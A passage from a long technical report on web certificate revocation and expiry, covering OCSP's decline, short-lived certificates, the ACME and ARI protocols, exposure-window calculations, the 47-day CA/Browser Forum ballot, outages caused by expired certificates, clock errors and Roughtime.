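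OCSP had little or no advantage for repeat visits, because a stored answer could last about a week. Browser makers that collect CRLs themselves can update revocation data more often. Firefox fetches CRLite updates every 12 hours, and a participant in the discussion of SC-063 inferred from Apple's policy that Apple checks for new CRLs every four hours. An early draft of the ballot would have required every CA to reissue its CRLs daily. One participant objected that reissuing an unchanged list does not improve security, and the final version applied the 24-hour deadline only to lists with new revocations.

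### Which CAs have kept OCSP

Kuster's *Certificate policy* (2024) quotes a message in which Valtteri Vuorikoski predicted, just before SC-063 took effect, that most CAs would keep OCSP for some time. He also thought operating systems might need a shared store of CRLs so that each program didn't have to download its own. On Linux, upki now provides something close to this.

He was right about the large commercial CAs. DigiCert announced in June 2026 that it would split the CRLs for its public website certificates into parts of about 9.5 MB from 15 September, but left its OCSP service unchanged. Sectigo's *OCSP and CRL access information* still tells network administrators to allow access to both services, even though a Sectigo employee endorsed SC-063. GlobalSign was still running OCSP responders in spring 2026, when its *OCSP Request Errors* (2026) reported problems with its delivery network.

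Google Trust Services planned to remove OCSP addresses from most of its certificates in the second half of 2025. Some customers asked for more time, and Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025) moved the date to 1 May 2026. Its status page still listed an OCSP service on 5 December 2026. The listing doesn't show whether new certificates still contain OCSP addresses, since a CA has to keep answering OCSP requests for older ones and the plan never covered all of Google's certificates.

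HARICA, a Greek CA that serves universities and research institutions, planned to drop OCSP addresses from new certificates in March 2026, with exceptions for older systems, and to close its responders by May 2027 (*Important Notice*). It removed the addresses on 27 March but forgot to update its published policy, which still required them. Chrome's root programme noticed the discrepancy in July, as HARICA (2026) reported on Mozilla's tracker.

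CAs have to revoke certificates that don't comply with the CA's own policies. HARICA had to replace nearly four months' worth of certificates because they lacked OCSP addresses, which its policy still required even though the industry no longer did. RedIRIS's *HARICA nos informa de lo siguiente* (2026) reproduces the letter that gave customers until 25 July, four days after it was sent. HARICA put the addresses back and said it would remove them again once it had corrected the policy.

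CAs that keep OCSP still have to follow the Forum's rules for it. NETLOCK (2026) reported that its OCSP service was out of compliance for 11 days before staff discovered the fault. At Microsoft PKI Services, Microsoft's CA, a new system included fractions of a second in the timestamps of its OCSP responses, which made some programs refuse to connect. Microsoft moved the traffic back to its old responders, which had known security compliance gaps.

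## How shorter lifetimes limit the use of a stolen key

A program that can't find out whether a certificate has been revoked can still check its expiry date. If the certificate expires within a few days, a stolen key soon stops being useful, even if nobody has noticed the theft. The idea of relying on fresh certificates is a year older than OCSP, but it became practical for ordinary websites only once software could renew certificates automatically.

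### Rivest's case against revocation lists

In *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998), the MIT cryptographer Ronald Rivest argued that most systems could do without CRLs. In one of his examples, an electronic badge-checker at the door of a sensitive room has to decide whether to rely on a certificate stating that Alice works for the company. If the company publishes its CRL every Monday and dismisses Alice on a Tuesday, the badge-checker could still let her in for the rest of the week.

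Rivest argued that Bob should decide how recent the evidence must be, because Bob bears the risk of a wrong decision. With a CRL, the CA decides instead, because it sets the publication schedule. Rivest also argued that Alice should fetch the evidence herself. She can contact the CA as easily as Bob can, she may be able to reuse the answer elsewhere, and Bob may be a busy server with many people to check. Finally, if Alice has to go back to the CA anyway, the simplest evidence it can give her is a new certificate, which someone dismissed yesterday couldn't get today.

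Rivest also disliked the usual rule that a certificate is good until its expiry date unless you hear otherwise, which means Bob must keep checking whether it has been revoked. He proposed a certificate with three dates. The CA would guarantee it from the first date to the second, expect it to remain good until the third, and not vouch for it after that. Between the second and third dates, when the certificate was only "probable", Bob could accept it for a minor transaction and demand a fresh one for a more important one.

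On the web, the site is in Alice's position and the browser is in Bob's. Unlike Bob, browsers have never been able to ask for anything more recent, and they accept any certificate that has not reached its notAfter date. Browser makers instead set one requirement for all sites by limiting how long certificates may last.

Rivest thought stolen keys needed a separate system, rather than fresh certificates. The owner of a stolen key would use it to sign a "suicide note" declaring it dead. A network of "suicide bureaus" would collect these notes and give other key holders a dated "certificate of health", stating that nobody had reported their key as compromised. Anyone deciding whether to trust a key would check this alongside the ordinary certificate. The web has no such bureaus, so the expiry date of the ordinary certificate has to limit the damage from stolen keys as well as from outdated facts.

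In *Certificate Revocation and Certificate Update*, Naor and Nissim (1998) considered frequent reissue and designed a scheme in which a CA could update all its certificates with one common message.

### The 2012 proposal for four-day certificates

Topalovic, Saeta and colleagues revived the idea in *Towards Short-Lived Certificates* in 2012, after Google announced that Chrome would stop making online revocation checks. They worried that Google alone would decide which revocations reached Chrome's users. They also pointed out that phones often received updates months late, and that several phone makers had still not blocked DigiNotar's certificates. Short-lived certificates would work on all these devices immediately, because every major browser already warned users about expired certificates.

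Under Topalovic and colleagues' proposal, a site would still pay for a year of service. The CA would give it a web address where its server could collect a new certificate every day, each valid for four days. If one collection failed, the site would have several days to fix the problem. The CA would revoke a certificate by not issuing the site any new ones. Topalovic and colleagues chose four days because browsers kept OCSP answers for about that long, so a stolen certificate would stop working about as soon as it would with OCSP.

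The CA would have to sign far more often, which normally means keeping its signing key on a connected machine where an intruder might reach it. To limit this risk, they suggested that the CA set its signing hardware to refuse any certificate lasting more than a few days, so that a single break-in would yield only certificates that soon expired. Alternatively, they suggested that the CA sign certificates in batches on an offline machine and store them until they became valid. Someone who stole a batch could not use the certificates without the websites' private keys.

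If a thief steals a shop's key while the shop has a one-year certificate, the thief can keep presenting that certificate after the shop switches to four-day ones. To prevent this, Topalovic and colleagues modified Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, to remember which sites used short-lived certificates and reject longer-lived ones from those sites.

The 2012 design's renewal program kept the same key pair and checked that the public key had not changed. A thief with the private key could therefore use it with each new certificate the site presented. The four-day limit would start only when the owner noticed the theft and the CA stopped issuing certificates. The design delivered revocations more reliably, but it did not protect a site whose owner never discovered the theft. To guard against an undiscovered theft, a site has to replace the key along with the certificate.

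### Automatic renewal with ACME

Websites also needed a common way for software to request certificates. Let's Encrypt's method became an internet standard, the Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME). APNIC's *Ten years of Let's Encrypt* (2026) reports that fewer than 40% of websites used encryption when Let's Encrypt became popular. At least 88% do now, and over 60% of those get their certificates from Let's Encrypt.

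For shop.example, the process works as follows.

1. A program on the shop's server, called an ACME client, generates a key pair and orders a certificate.
2. The CA sets a challenge to prove control of the domain. The client can place a value on the website, answer a special TLS handshake or add a record to the domain's DNS entry.
3. The CA checks the result and signs the certificate, and the client downloads it.
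4. The client installs the certificate and its private key, and tells the web server to load them.
5. The client repeats the process before the certificate expires. Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* recommends renewing about two thirds of the way through the lifetime.

A 90-day certificate therefore gets a replacement on about day 60, which leaves a renewal margin of 30 days.

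Let's Encrypt says that proving control of the domain is the hardest part for many of its users. The renewal program needs live access to the website or its DNS records, and some operators don't want to give it that access. Let's Encrypt has been working on a new challenge, DNS-PERSIST-01, in which the owner adds a DNS record once and leaves it in place for later renewals. In December 2025, Let's Encrypt expected it to be ready in 2026.

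### How a CA can ask for early renewal

A client that renews its certificate on a fixed timetable gets no warning that the certificate is about to be revoked. ACME Renewal Information (ARI) lets the CA provide that warning. *RFC 9773* (Gable), the ARI standard, describes a client that regularly checks with the CA to find out when to renew a particular certificate.

The CA's answer gives the start and end times of a renewal window. In Gable's example, the window runs from 04:00 on 2 January to 04:00 on 3 January, and the CA tells the client to ask again in six hours. The client picks a random moment within the window so that renewals don't all reach the CA at once. If that moment has already passed, the client renews immediately, so a CA that wants urgent renewals can publish a window entirely in the past.

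This could help a CA meet the 24-hour deadline for revoking certificates. Gable suggests allowing 12 hours to investigate the problem, six for clients to ask for their new renewal windows and six for them to renew. A client can name the old certificate when it orders the new one, so the CA knows when it can revoke the old one without taking the site down. DigiCert said it revoked certificates late because customers were slow to replace them.

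ARI speeds up the replacement, but a thief can still use the old certificate until it expires or browsers receive notice of its revocation. ARI also depends on the client's clock. If the clock is slow enough, a renewal window that the CA has set in the past still appears to be in the future, and the client waits. A client that can't get a valid response tries again later and can fall back on its normal renewal schedule, so an ARI outage need not stop routine renewals.

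### How long a stolen key remains useful

The exposure window defined earlier is W = min(N + P + R, E), where E is the time from the theft to the certificate's expiry. If nobody notices the theft, or the browser never receives the revocation information, revocation has no effect and W = E.

Let L be the certificate's lifetime and f the fraction of it that passes before the site replaces both the certificate and the key. The certificate is then in service for fL days. If a thief copies the key when the certificate is t days old, it remains good for L − t more days. The worst case is a theft on the first day, which gives the thief the full L. If the theft is equally likely at any time in service, the certificate's average age at the theft is fL/2, so the average exposure is

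L − fL/2 = L(1 − f/2).

A 90-day certificate that is replaced on day 60 is on average 30 days old when its key is stolen, which leaves an average of 60 days before it expires. The same average applies across many sites if a bug such as Heartbleed exposes all their keys on one day, as long as the ages of their certificates are evenly spread from 0 to 60 days.

The table assumes renewal at two thirds of the lifetime, except for the 160-hour certificate, which the site replaces halfway through.

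| Lifetime | Longest use by a thief | Average use by a thief | Renewals a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 days | 398 days | 265 days | 1.4 |
| 200 days | 200 days | 133 days | 2.7 |
| 90 days | 90 days | 60 days | 6.1 |
| 47 days | 47 days | 31 days | 11.6 |
| 45 days | 45 days | 30 days | 12.2 |
| 160 hours | 6.7 days | 5 days | 110 |

Let's Encrypt's *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert* advises renewing these certificates every two to three days, slightly earlier than assumed in the table. Renewing earlier raises the average exposure to between 5.2 and 5.7 days, because renewal does not affect the certificate the thief already holds, and a site that renews early always has a fairly new certificate to steal.

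Equivalently, the average exposure is half the sum of the lifetime and the renewal margin, so each extra day of margin adds half a day to the average. With a 90-day certificate, moving the renewal from day 60 to day 45 gives the operator 15 more days to fix a failed renewal, but raises the average exposure from 60 days to 67.5. Only a shorter lifetime reduces the worst-case exposure.

Short lifetimes can help even where revocation works well. In the earlier example, the owner noticed the theft after 30 days, and Firefox with CRLite stopped accepting the certificate by about day 32. A stolen 47-day certificate would expire after 31 days on average, and every browser that checks the date would then reject it, even if the owner never noticed the theft.

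### What expiry cannot stop

All these figures assume that each renewal creates a new key. Suppose a site renews a 45-day certificate every 30 days but changes its key only after 12 certificates. The twelfth certificate begins on day 330 and expires on day 375. A thief who copied the key on the first day could use it for 375 days by collecting each new certificate from the site. Ristić's *Consider Short-Lived Certificates* names prolonged use of the same private key as one of the two main problems with long-lived certificates. Shorter certificates solve this problem only if the renewal software replaces the key.

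Replacing the key doesn't help while the intruder is still on the server, because the intruder can copy each new key as the client creates it. Expiry limits the use of a stolen key only after the owner has removed the intruder. Even then, a key copied on the intruder's last day on the server could remain useful for up to 45 more days if its certificate lasts 45 days.

The intruder may also copy the key to the site's ACME account. After an account passes a domain check, Let's Encrypt lets it obtain more certificates for that domain for up to 30 days without another check. A thief could therefore order a 90-day certificate for their own key on day 30, and the certificate would work until 120 days after the check. Let's Encrypt plans to cut the 30 days to seven hours in 2028, when its certificates will last 45 days. A certificate obtained this way would then work for little more than 45 days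 after the check.

Expiry also doesn't stop the DNS hijacker Langley described, who can keep getting new certificates from any CA while controlling the domain. Even if shop.example uses six-day certificates, an impostor can request a 200-day certificate, the longest the rules now allow, from another CA. The site's choice limits only how long its own keys can be used, so limiting the lifetime of an impostor's certificate requires a maximum that binds every CA.

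### Certificates that outlive control of a domain

Certificates also become outdated when no key has been stolen. In *Short-lived Certificates Reduce the Risk of Website Impersonation*, Ma compares this to moving house and finding that the previous owner's keys still open the door.

When a site changes hosting company, the old host can still hold the private key for a valid certificate. Many hosts generate and store the key themselves, and the site's owner never receives a copy. In *Managed TLS Under Migration*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) set up test domains on four such platforms, waited for each to obtain a certificate, then moved the domains elsewhere and kept connecting directly to the old platforms. All four went on presenting the old certificate until it expired, and none revoked it. In each case, only expiry ended the old host's ability to impersonate the site. An attacker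 would still have to send visitors to the old host, and four unnamed platforms are a small sample.

A certificate can also remain valid after its domain registration lapses. In *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese (2026) collected 52.2 million certificates for 23.6 million newly registered domains between October 2025 and April 2026. They estimated when each registration had ended and checked whether its certificates were still valid. At a typical moment, about 2.7% of the valid certificates were for registrations that had ended.

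Researchers tracked about 675,000 certificates that were still valid when their domains' registrations ended, following them until they expired. The median certificate remained valid for 75 days after the registration ended, because nearly all of them were 90-day certificates for domains that lasted only a few weeks. Around 40% of the domains disappeared within five days, the period in which a registrar can return a domain. Someone could register a domain, get a certificate, return the domain on the fifth day and keep a working certificate for another 85 days.

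CAs revoked only 4.3% of the leftover certificates. When they did, the median certificate lost 82 days of remaining life, so revocation was effective in the few cases where someone requested it. In about 33,000 cases, someone else registered the domain while the old certificate was still valid, and CAs revoked only 11.6% of those certificates. About 7,300 certificates were still in use on a server after the new registration, typically for another 49 days. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues did not establish that anyone had used them to impersonate the new owner.

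The 2.7% probably overstates the problem for the web as a whole, since new domains are unusually short-lived, but the method also misses domains that change hands without lapsing. Shorter lifetimes should help a good deal. If the median certificate has 75 of its 90 days left when the domain disappears, a 45-day certificate issued on the same day would have about 30 days left.

Thottungal Valapu and colleagues also studied systems whose permissions, unlike web certificates, have no expiry date. Maven Central, a library of Java software, lets people publish under a domain's name once they have proved that they control it, and never checks again. About 15% of those permissions have outlived the domain registration. Nearly a quarter of the links created by an older method of connecting domains to cryptocurrency wallets on the Ethereum blockchain are also outdated, and nobody has ever cleared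 one. A newer method checks the domain's records at every use and leaves no outdated links. The percentages are not strictly comparable with those for web certificates, because these systems have had years to accumulate outdated entries, while the web sample covers about six months.

### The vote to reduce the maximum to 47 days

Clint Wilson of Apple proposed the current schedule in ballot SC-081v3. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records that 25 CAs voted for it, none voted against and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted for it. Voting closed on 11 April 2025, and the change took effect on 16 May (Zacharopoulos, *Results of Review Period*, 2025).

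The ballot shortened both the maximum lifetime of a certificate and the period for which a CA can reuse a check of domain control. Encryption Consulting's *Stronger Security with TLS Certificates in 47-day Validity by 2029* lists both limits. Their sum is the longest time a browser may rely on one check.

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Maximum age of the domain check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
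| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

Wilson argued mainly that a certificate records what was true on the day the CA issued it and becomes less reliable as time passes. He said more frequent checks would also limit the harm from a CA's mistakes and make it easier to replace a weak cryptographic algorithm quickly. He said revocation was a useful complement but depended on too many parties acting, whereas browsers' enforcement of expiry dates was "incredibly reliable". He added that CAs already had to revoke some certificates within 24 hours, so their customers should be able to replace a certificate within a day.

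The 47-day limit has no special significance. In *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested*, Wilson (2024) explained that he had raised the figure from 45 so that CAs could issue 45-day certificates without coming too close to the limit. A site that renews a 45-day certificate at two thirds of its lifetime does so every 30 days. According to the minutes of a February call (CA/Browser Forum, 2025), Wilson said that each reduction brings the same kind of benefit by leaving fewer certificates at risk.

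Two weeks later, a participant asked which attacks the shorter periods for reusing checks would have prevented. According to the CA/Browser Forum (2025) minutes, Wilson agreed that evidence of widespread attacks would make the change easier to defend, but said it would be too late by the time such evidence existed.

The CAs that abstained raised similar doubts. In replies to Wilson's *Voting Period Begins* (2025), IdenTrust supported automation but was not convinced that shorter lifetimes would make certificates more secure when the CA had also verified the organisation behind the site. Japan Registry Services agreed with the aim but was unsure its customers could meet the timetable. South Korea's MOIS, whose vote arrived too late to count, expected more work for operators and more service interruptions.

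Helme reproduces two more statements in *Shorter certificates are coming*. SECOM Trust Systems said it could not explain to customers why a 47-day limit was worth the extra cost over a 90-day one. TWCA thought the last cut, from 100 days to 47, was too drastic, and feared that sites unable to automate would give up HTTPS. Helme dismissed that fear and argued that manual renewal was already impractical at 90 days.

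The exposure formula supports part of SECOM's and TWCA's case. Shortening the certificate lifetime from 398 days to 200 cuts the average time a thief can use a stolen key by 132 days and adds between one and two renewals a year. Shortening it from 100 days to 47 cuts that time by only 35 days and adds about six renewals a year. For someone who installs certificates by hand, the last step therefore adds the most work for the smallest reduction in exposure. For a site with working automation, six more renewals add almost no work, so the disagreement is largely about how many sites can automate by 2029.

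IdenTrust's doubt is harder to support for stolen keys. A stolen key works just as well if the CA has verified the company, so the formula gives the same result. The CA also doesn't have to verify the organisation again at each renewal, because the ballot still lets it reuse an earlier check for up to 398 days.

### Six-day and 45-day certificates at Let's Encrypt

Let's Encrypt is shortening certificate lifetimes faster than the rules require. It issued its first six-day certificate to itself in February 2025 and made them available to everyone in January 2026. They last 160 hours, short enough that the industry's rules don't require revocation. Let's Encrypt's *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* says there is no plan to make them the default, because not every operator is ready to renew that often. The six-day lifetime is compulsory for certificates that identify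 a server by its numerical internet address instead of a domain name, because those addresses change hands more often.

Its standard certificates are getting shorter in stages.

| Date | Change at Let's Encrypt |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2026 | 160-hour certificates available to everyone who asks for them |
| 13 May 2026 | 45-day certificates for users who choose the "tlsserver" profile |
| 10 February 2027 | Default lifetime falls from 90 days to 64, and reuse of domain checks from 30 days to 10 |
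| 16 February 2028 | Default lifetime falls to 45 days, and reuse of domain checks to seven hours |

Let's Encrypt (2026) confirmed that the May change went ahead. But its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, updated in July 2026, says that the vast majority of its certificates still last 90 days. Let's Encrypt chose that length in 2015 because it was short enough to encourage automation and long enough for people to renew by hand if they had to.

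Most web certificates now last about 90 days. TechnologyChecker's *We Analyzed 8.7 Billion SSL Certificates in Q1 2026* found that 86.6% of certificates issued in the first quarter lasted between 47 and 100 days. It also reported, citing Cloudflare data, that the share lasting 200 days or more fell from 4.0% to 0.14% in April, after the new maximum lifetime took effect.

These figures overrepresent sites with short-lived certificates because they count certificates, and those sites need more of them. If half of all sites renewed 90-day certificates every 60 days and the other half renewed 398-day certificates after the same two-thirds of their lifetime, the first half would account for about 82% of new certificates. TechnologyChecker's *Certificate Authority Market Share 2026* (2026) gives the same warning about Let's Encrypt's 54.5% share of certificates issued in June.

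Counts of websites avoid this distortion. Helme (2026) surveyed the million most popular sites for *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* and found 302,116 with certificates from Let's Encrypt and 203,436 with certificates from Google Trust Services. Just over half of these sites therefore use one of two CAs that issue free certificates automatically.

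## What goes wrong when credentials expire

About half of the most popular websites now depend on two CAs for new certificates. If the supply stops, the sites will stop working when their current certificates expire, because expiry is a hard-fail rule. Browsers usually accept a certificate when they can't check whether the CA has revoked it, but they block the page with a warning when the certificate has expired. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* notes that a site with no encryption gets only a subtle notice in the address bar. A site can therefore lose more visitors by letting its certificate expire than by having none.

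### The renewal margin

If a certificate lasts for a time L and the site renews it after a fraction f of that time, the renewal margin between planned renewal and expiry is

L(1 − f).

This is how long the CA, the network or the site's own software can be out of order before visitors notice. Certbot, a widely used ACME client, renews when a third of the lifetime is left, or half if the lifetime is shorter than ten days, according to EFF (2025), the digital rights group that maintains it. For Let's Encrypt's standard and six-day certificates, this gives

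90 days × (1 − 2/3) = 30 days

160 hours × (1 − 1/2) = 80 hours.

Let's Encrypt recommends running the client at least once a day. If a client that runs once a day checks a 160-hour certificate just before the halfway point, when renewal is due, it will not try to renew until almost 24 hours later. That leaves about 56 hours before the certificate expires, rather than 80.

Renewing on a fixed timetable becomes riskier as certificate lifetimes shrink. A client that renews every 60 days has 30 days to spare before a 90-day certificate expires. When Let's Encrypt's default lifetime falls to 64 days in February 2027, it will have four. When the default falls to 45 days a year later, each certificate will expire 15 days before the client tries to replace it. Let's Encrypt has warned its users about this and advises them to set up alerts for missed renewals.

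### How long CAs have stopped issuing certificates

Some stoppages are accidents. In July 2025, Let's Encrypt upgraded the last of four internal DNS servers, and all four stopped looking up outside names. Let's Encrypt's *2025.07.21 Complete API outage* (2025) explains that the fault also affected its diagnostic tools, so engineers could not easily tell whether their repairs were working. A faulty network change stopped issuance again that December, for 45 minutes (Let's Encrypt's *2025.12.16 ACME API Outage* (2025)). At Google's CA, validation errors stayed elevated for more than 12 hours, according to Google Trust Services' *Increased MPCAA validation errors* (2025).

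CAs also stop issuing certificates on purpose. Let's Encrypt reported in *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026) that certificates linking its new roots to its older ones lacked a required field. It turned off issuance while it corrected its configuration, for about two and a half hours according to the status updates in Pingoru's *Let's Encrypt incident* (2026).

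GlobalSign stopped issuing certificates in September 2011, after someone who claimed to have hacked DigiNotar also claimed to have broken into GlobalSign. Investigators found a breach of one outlying web server but no sign that the intruder had reached the systems that issue certificates, according to GlobalSign's statement in Dark Reading's *GlobalSign* (2011). By then, the company had issued no certificates for nine days.

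| Stoppage | Length | Share of a 30-day margin | Share of an 80-hour margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt, December 2025 | 45 minutes | 0.1% | 1% |
| Let's Encrypt, May 2026 | 2 hours 26 minutes | 0.3% | 3% |
| Let's Encrypt, July 2025 | 7 hours 47 minutes | 1% | 10% |
| Google Trust Services, April 2025 (partial) | 12 hours 41 minutes | 2% | 16% |
| GlobalSign, September 2011 | 9 days | 30% | 270% |

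The four recent stoppages were much shorter than either margin, but a repeat of GlobalSign's nine-day stoppage would exceed the shorter one. If sites with 160-hour certificates renew at evenly spread times, they have between 80 and 160 hours left when a stoppage begins. None goes offline in the first 80 hours, half are offline after 120, and all are offline after 160. In a nine-day stoppage, these sites would each be offline for between 56 and 136 hours unless they switched to another CA. Sites that renew 90-day certificates on day 60 would have no outage.

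A CA that suspects a break-in should stop issuing certificates until it knows more. Very short-lived certificates make stopping more disruptive, because the CA's customers start going offline within days.

Using two CAs reduces the risk. Helme alternates between Let's Encrypt and Google Trust Services for his six-day certificates. He also obtained a certificate from Google that lasted only 25 hours. If he renewed such a certificate halfway through its life, he would have 12.5 hours left before it expired, slightly less than the length of Google's April 2025 incident.

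### Ericsson and O2, December 2018

A renewal margin helps only if someone tries to renew. At 04:30 on 6 December 2018, the British mobile operator O2 lost its data services because a certificate in software from its supplier Ericsson had expired. *O2 network outage* (2019), by the communications regulator Ofcom, says the failure affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers and customers of other companies that use its network.

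O2 and Ericsson took about 12 hours to find a fix. They then restored service in stages to avoid overloading the network, and the last 4G services returned at 03:12 the next day, almost 23 hours after the failure began. SoftBank users in Japan, London's public transport timetable service and some NHS trusts also had problems, according to Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018). The failure affected more than 11 countries, according to Daffron and Quantrill's *Expired certificates to blame in O2 outage* (2018). Ericsson's chief executive said the company was decommissioning the faulty software (IT-Online's *Ericsson working to restore O2 services in the UK* (2018)).

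O2 could not have renewed the certificate itself, because Ericsson had hardcoded it into the software. Ericsson had not told O2 that this was a risk. Ofcom judged that O2's tests of new software were robust but not designed to find this kind of error, and closed its investigation without finding a breach. It now asks network operators how they manage expiring certificates.

### Firefox add-ons, May 2019

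Firefox accepts only add-ons that Mozilla has signed. Just after 01:00 UTC on 4 May 2019, a certificate needed to verify nearly all of those signatures expired. Firefox had more than 15,000 add-ons at the time, and most of them stopped working for millions of users.

Mozilla knew when the certificate would expire and had already generated a replacement. Saint-Andre and Miller (2019), in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*, found that the teams responsible for signing thought Firefox ignored the dates on signing certificates. Firefox did ignore the dates on each add-on's own certificate, but it still checked those on the intermediate certificate above it. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) adds that Mozilla's test plan did not cover expiry.

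Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) describes the repair. Firefox checked add-ons about once every 24 hours, so add-ons still worked for many users. Mozilla first sent out a change that suppressed the check to protect those users while it worked on a permanent fix. Re-signing every add-on would have taken too long, and some users would have had to reinstall theirs by hand. Mozilla instead made a new intermediate certificate with the same name and public key as the expired one, which made the existing signatures valid again.

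The root key needed to sign this certificate was in a device that Mozilla kept offline for security, and an engineer had to drive to it. Mozilla began distributing the fix less than nine hours after the failure, and most users had it 6 to 12 hours after that. Mozilla sent the fix through a system built for research studies, which could not reach Firefox for Android, very old versions of Firefox or people who had opted out of studies. Most of these users had to wait for a new version of the browser. Some people also lost data stored by their add-ons.

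### Chromecasts, March 2025

Chromecasts are small Google devices that play video or music from a phone through a television or speaker. On 9 March 2025, an intermediate certificate for the second-generation Chromecast and the Chromecast Audio expired after ten years, as Thomson (2025) reported for The Register. Phones could then no longer connect to the devices and displayed a message that the devices were untrusted.

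Many owners responded by resetting their devices to factory settings, which Cluley (2025), in *Chromecast chaos*, called the typical user's natural reaction. Several said they were following Google's troubleshooting instructions. But a reset device had to be set up again, and the expired certificate prevented that too.

According to Google (2025), new firmware began reaching devices on 13 March and was due to reach all users the next day. The firmware could only reach devices connected to the internet. Owners who had reset their devices needed a new version of Google's phone app, which did not reach everyone until 20 March, 11 days after the certificate expired.

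### Missed renewals and unreachable devices

Automation would have solved only part of the problem in these three cases. An ACME client can replace a website's certificate because the server is online and the client has permission to install a new one. Ericsson's certificate was hardcoded, so replacing it required changing the software. Chromecasts could receive updates, but owners who reset them cut off the connection the update needed.

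A device that relies on an expiring credential needs a way to receive a replacement after the old one has expired. Mozilla concluded that it needed a channel for urgent updates that would work when everything else was down. The channel had to be separate from the research system, which some users had sensibly turned off. Mozilla also planned to list everything in Firefox that could fail on a particular date.

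Such faults are fairly easy to find in advance. Saint-Andre and Miller recommended setting the clocks on some test machines to future dates. This would probably have exposed all three faults, because each certificate had a known expiry date and the software failed as soon as that date passed. They also pointed out that Mozilla's next deadline was in 2025, when the emergency certificate was due to expire.

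### Wrong clocks

Enforcing an expiry date also depends on the clock of the device that checks it. If the clock is behind, the device can accept expired certificates and reject new ones whose start date still appears to be in the future. If the clock is ahead, the device can reject certificates that are still good.

Google measured how often this happened on the web using 361 million reports of certificate warnings that Chrome users volunteered between April 2016 and March 2017 (Acer, Stark and colleagues, *Where the Wild Warnings Are*, 2017). The researchers attributed a warning to the user's clock if the certificate was valid by the clock on Google's server and Google's web crawler had not found the same date error on the site.

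| Operating system | Share of warnings caused by a wrong clock |
|---|---|
| Windows | 33.5% |
| macOS | 8.7% |
| Android | 8.5% |
| ChromeOS | 1.7% |

The user's clock was more than a day slow in 6.7% of reports and more than a day fast in only 0.05%. These figures are almost ten years old, and they cover only cases where Chrome showed a warning. The study could not measure how often a slow clock led Chrome to accept an expired certificate, which is the more dangerous error, because the user then saw no warning and Google received no report.

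Acer and colleagues saw a jump in clock errors in September 2016, when Google introduced newly issued certificates at short notice. Short-lived certificates make such errors more common because they are always fairly new, and a computer with a slow clock can reject a new certificate as not yet valid. Let's Encrypt set the start date of its first six-day certificate about an hour before the time of issue, which helps only computers whose clocks are slow by less than that. A computer whose clock is three days behind will reject a 90-day certificate for roughly the first three of its 60 days in service, or 5% of the time. If the site instead uses 160-hour certificates and replaces each one halfway through its life, the same computer will reject them about 90% of the time.

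The renewal margin determines how far ahead a clock can safely be. A site that renews on time always has at least 30 days left on a 90-day certificate, so a clock that is four days fast causes no trouble. With a 160-hour certificate and an 80-hour margin, a browser with the same clock would reject the certificate about a fifth of the time. *All extensions disabled due to expiration of intermediate signing cert* (braiamp, 2019), a Mozilla bug report filed during the Firefox failure, mentions people who had apparently lost their add-ons early because their clocks were a day ahead.

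People also change clocks on purpose. Acer and colleagues suspected that some users had set theirs back to get around software licences or cheat in games. Some Chromecast owners set up their devices again by changing the date on their phones to before 9 March. An attacker who can set back the clock on a victim's device can keep using an expired certificate, so expiry limits the exposure window only if the clock is right.

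### Getting the time from a source the device can verify

Most computers set their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which in its basic form lacks essential security features. A newer version, Network Time Security, protects the messages but gives clients no way to check that the server's time is correct. A device without the correct time may also need a secure connection to get it, but it can't check the server's certificate until it has the correct time.

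*Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) describes a protocol that avoids this. The device comes with a list of time servers and their long-term public keys, which ideally never change. The device gets the time as follows.

1. The device sends a server a nonce, as an OCSP client can.
2. The server signs a reply containing the time, a margin of error and a value that depends on the nonce. To save work, it can cover many requests with one signature.
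3. The device checks the signature with the key it already has. The nonce shows that the server signed the reply after the device sent its request.
4. The device asks other servers in turn and links each request to the reply before it, which proves the order in which the servers answered.

Suppose server A's reply gives the time as 12:00, and server B's reply, which must have come later, gives it as 11:00. If each reply gives a margin of error of ten seconds, at least one is wrong. The device can send both signed replies to others as evidence. Two replies don't show which server is at fault, so a longer list of servers is better.

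The IESG, the group that approves internet standards, has approved Roughtime for publication as an experimental protocol. Ladd and Dansarie leave open who would maintain the lists of servers and judge reports of misconduct. Roughtime also can't stop someone who controls the network from blocking every reply. The device would then have to trust its own clock or refuse to work, the same choice between soft-fail and hard-fail that browsers faced with OCSP.

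### Ending service by not renewing

Expiry also gives power to whoever issues the renewals. A CA can end service by simply not renewing a certificate, whereas to revoke one it has to announce the revocation in a list that anyone can download. Certificate Transparency logs don't show refusals either, because they record only the certificates that CAs issue. An outsider who finds an expired certificate can't tell whether the CA refused to renew it, a payment failed or the owner forgot.

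Russian websites could no longer renew their certificates in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Sanctions prevented Western CAs from accepting their payments, according to TechRadar's *Russia creates its own TLS certificate authority to bypass sanctions*. In a report with the same title, Toulas (2022) wrote that browsers were blocking sites with expired certificates. Russia responded by creating its own CA, but a new CA helps only if browsers trust it.

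Shorter certificate lifetimes make a CA's refusal to renew take effect sooner. If a CA stops renewing at a random point in a site's renewal cycle, the site has on average 60 days left on a 90-day certificate, but only five on a 160-hour one. A thief with a stolen key would have the same average time to use it, so shortening lifetimes to limit thieves equally reduces the time an owner has to challenge the refusal or find another CA.

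If one certificate authority (CA) turns a website owner away, the owner can usually go to another. Someone who depends on a single issuer has no alternative, so they would need a right to advance notice and to an appeal that could finish before the credential expires.

### Whether frequent renewal prevents failures

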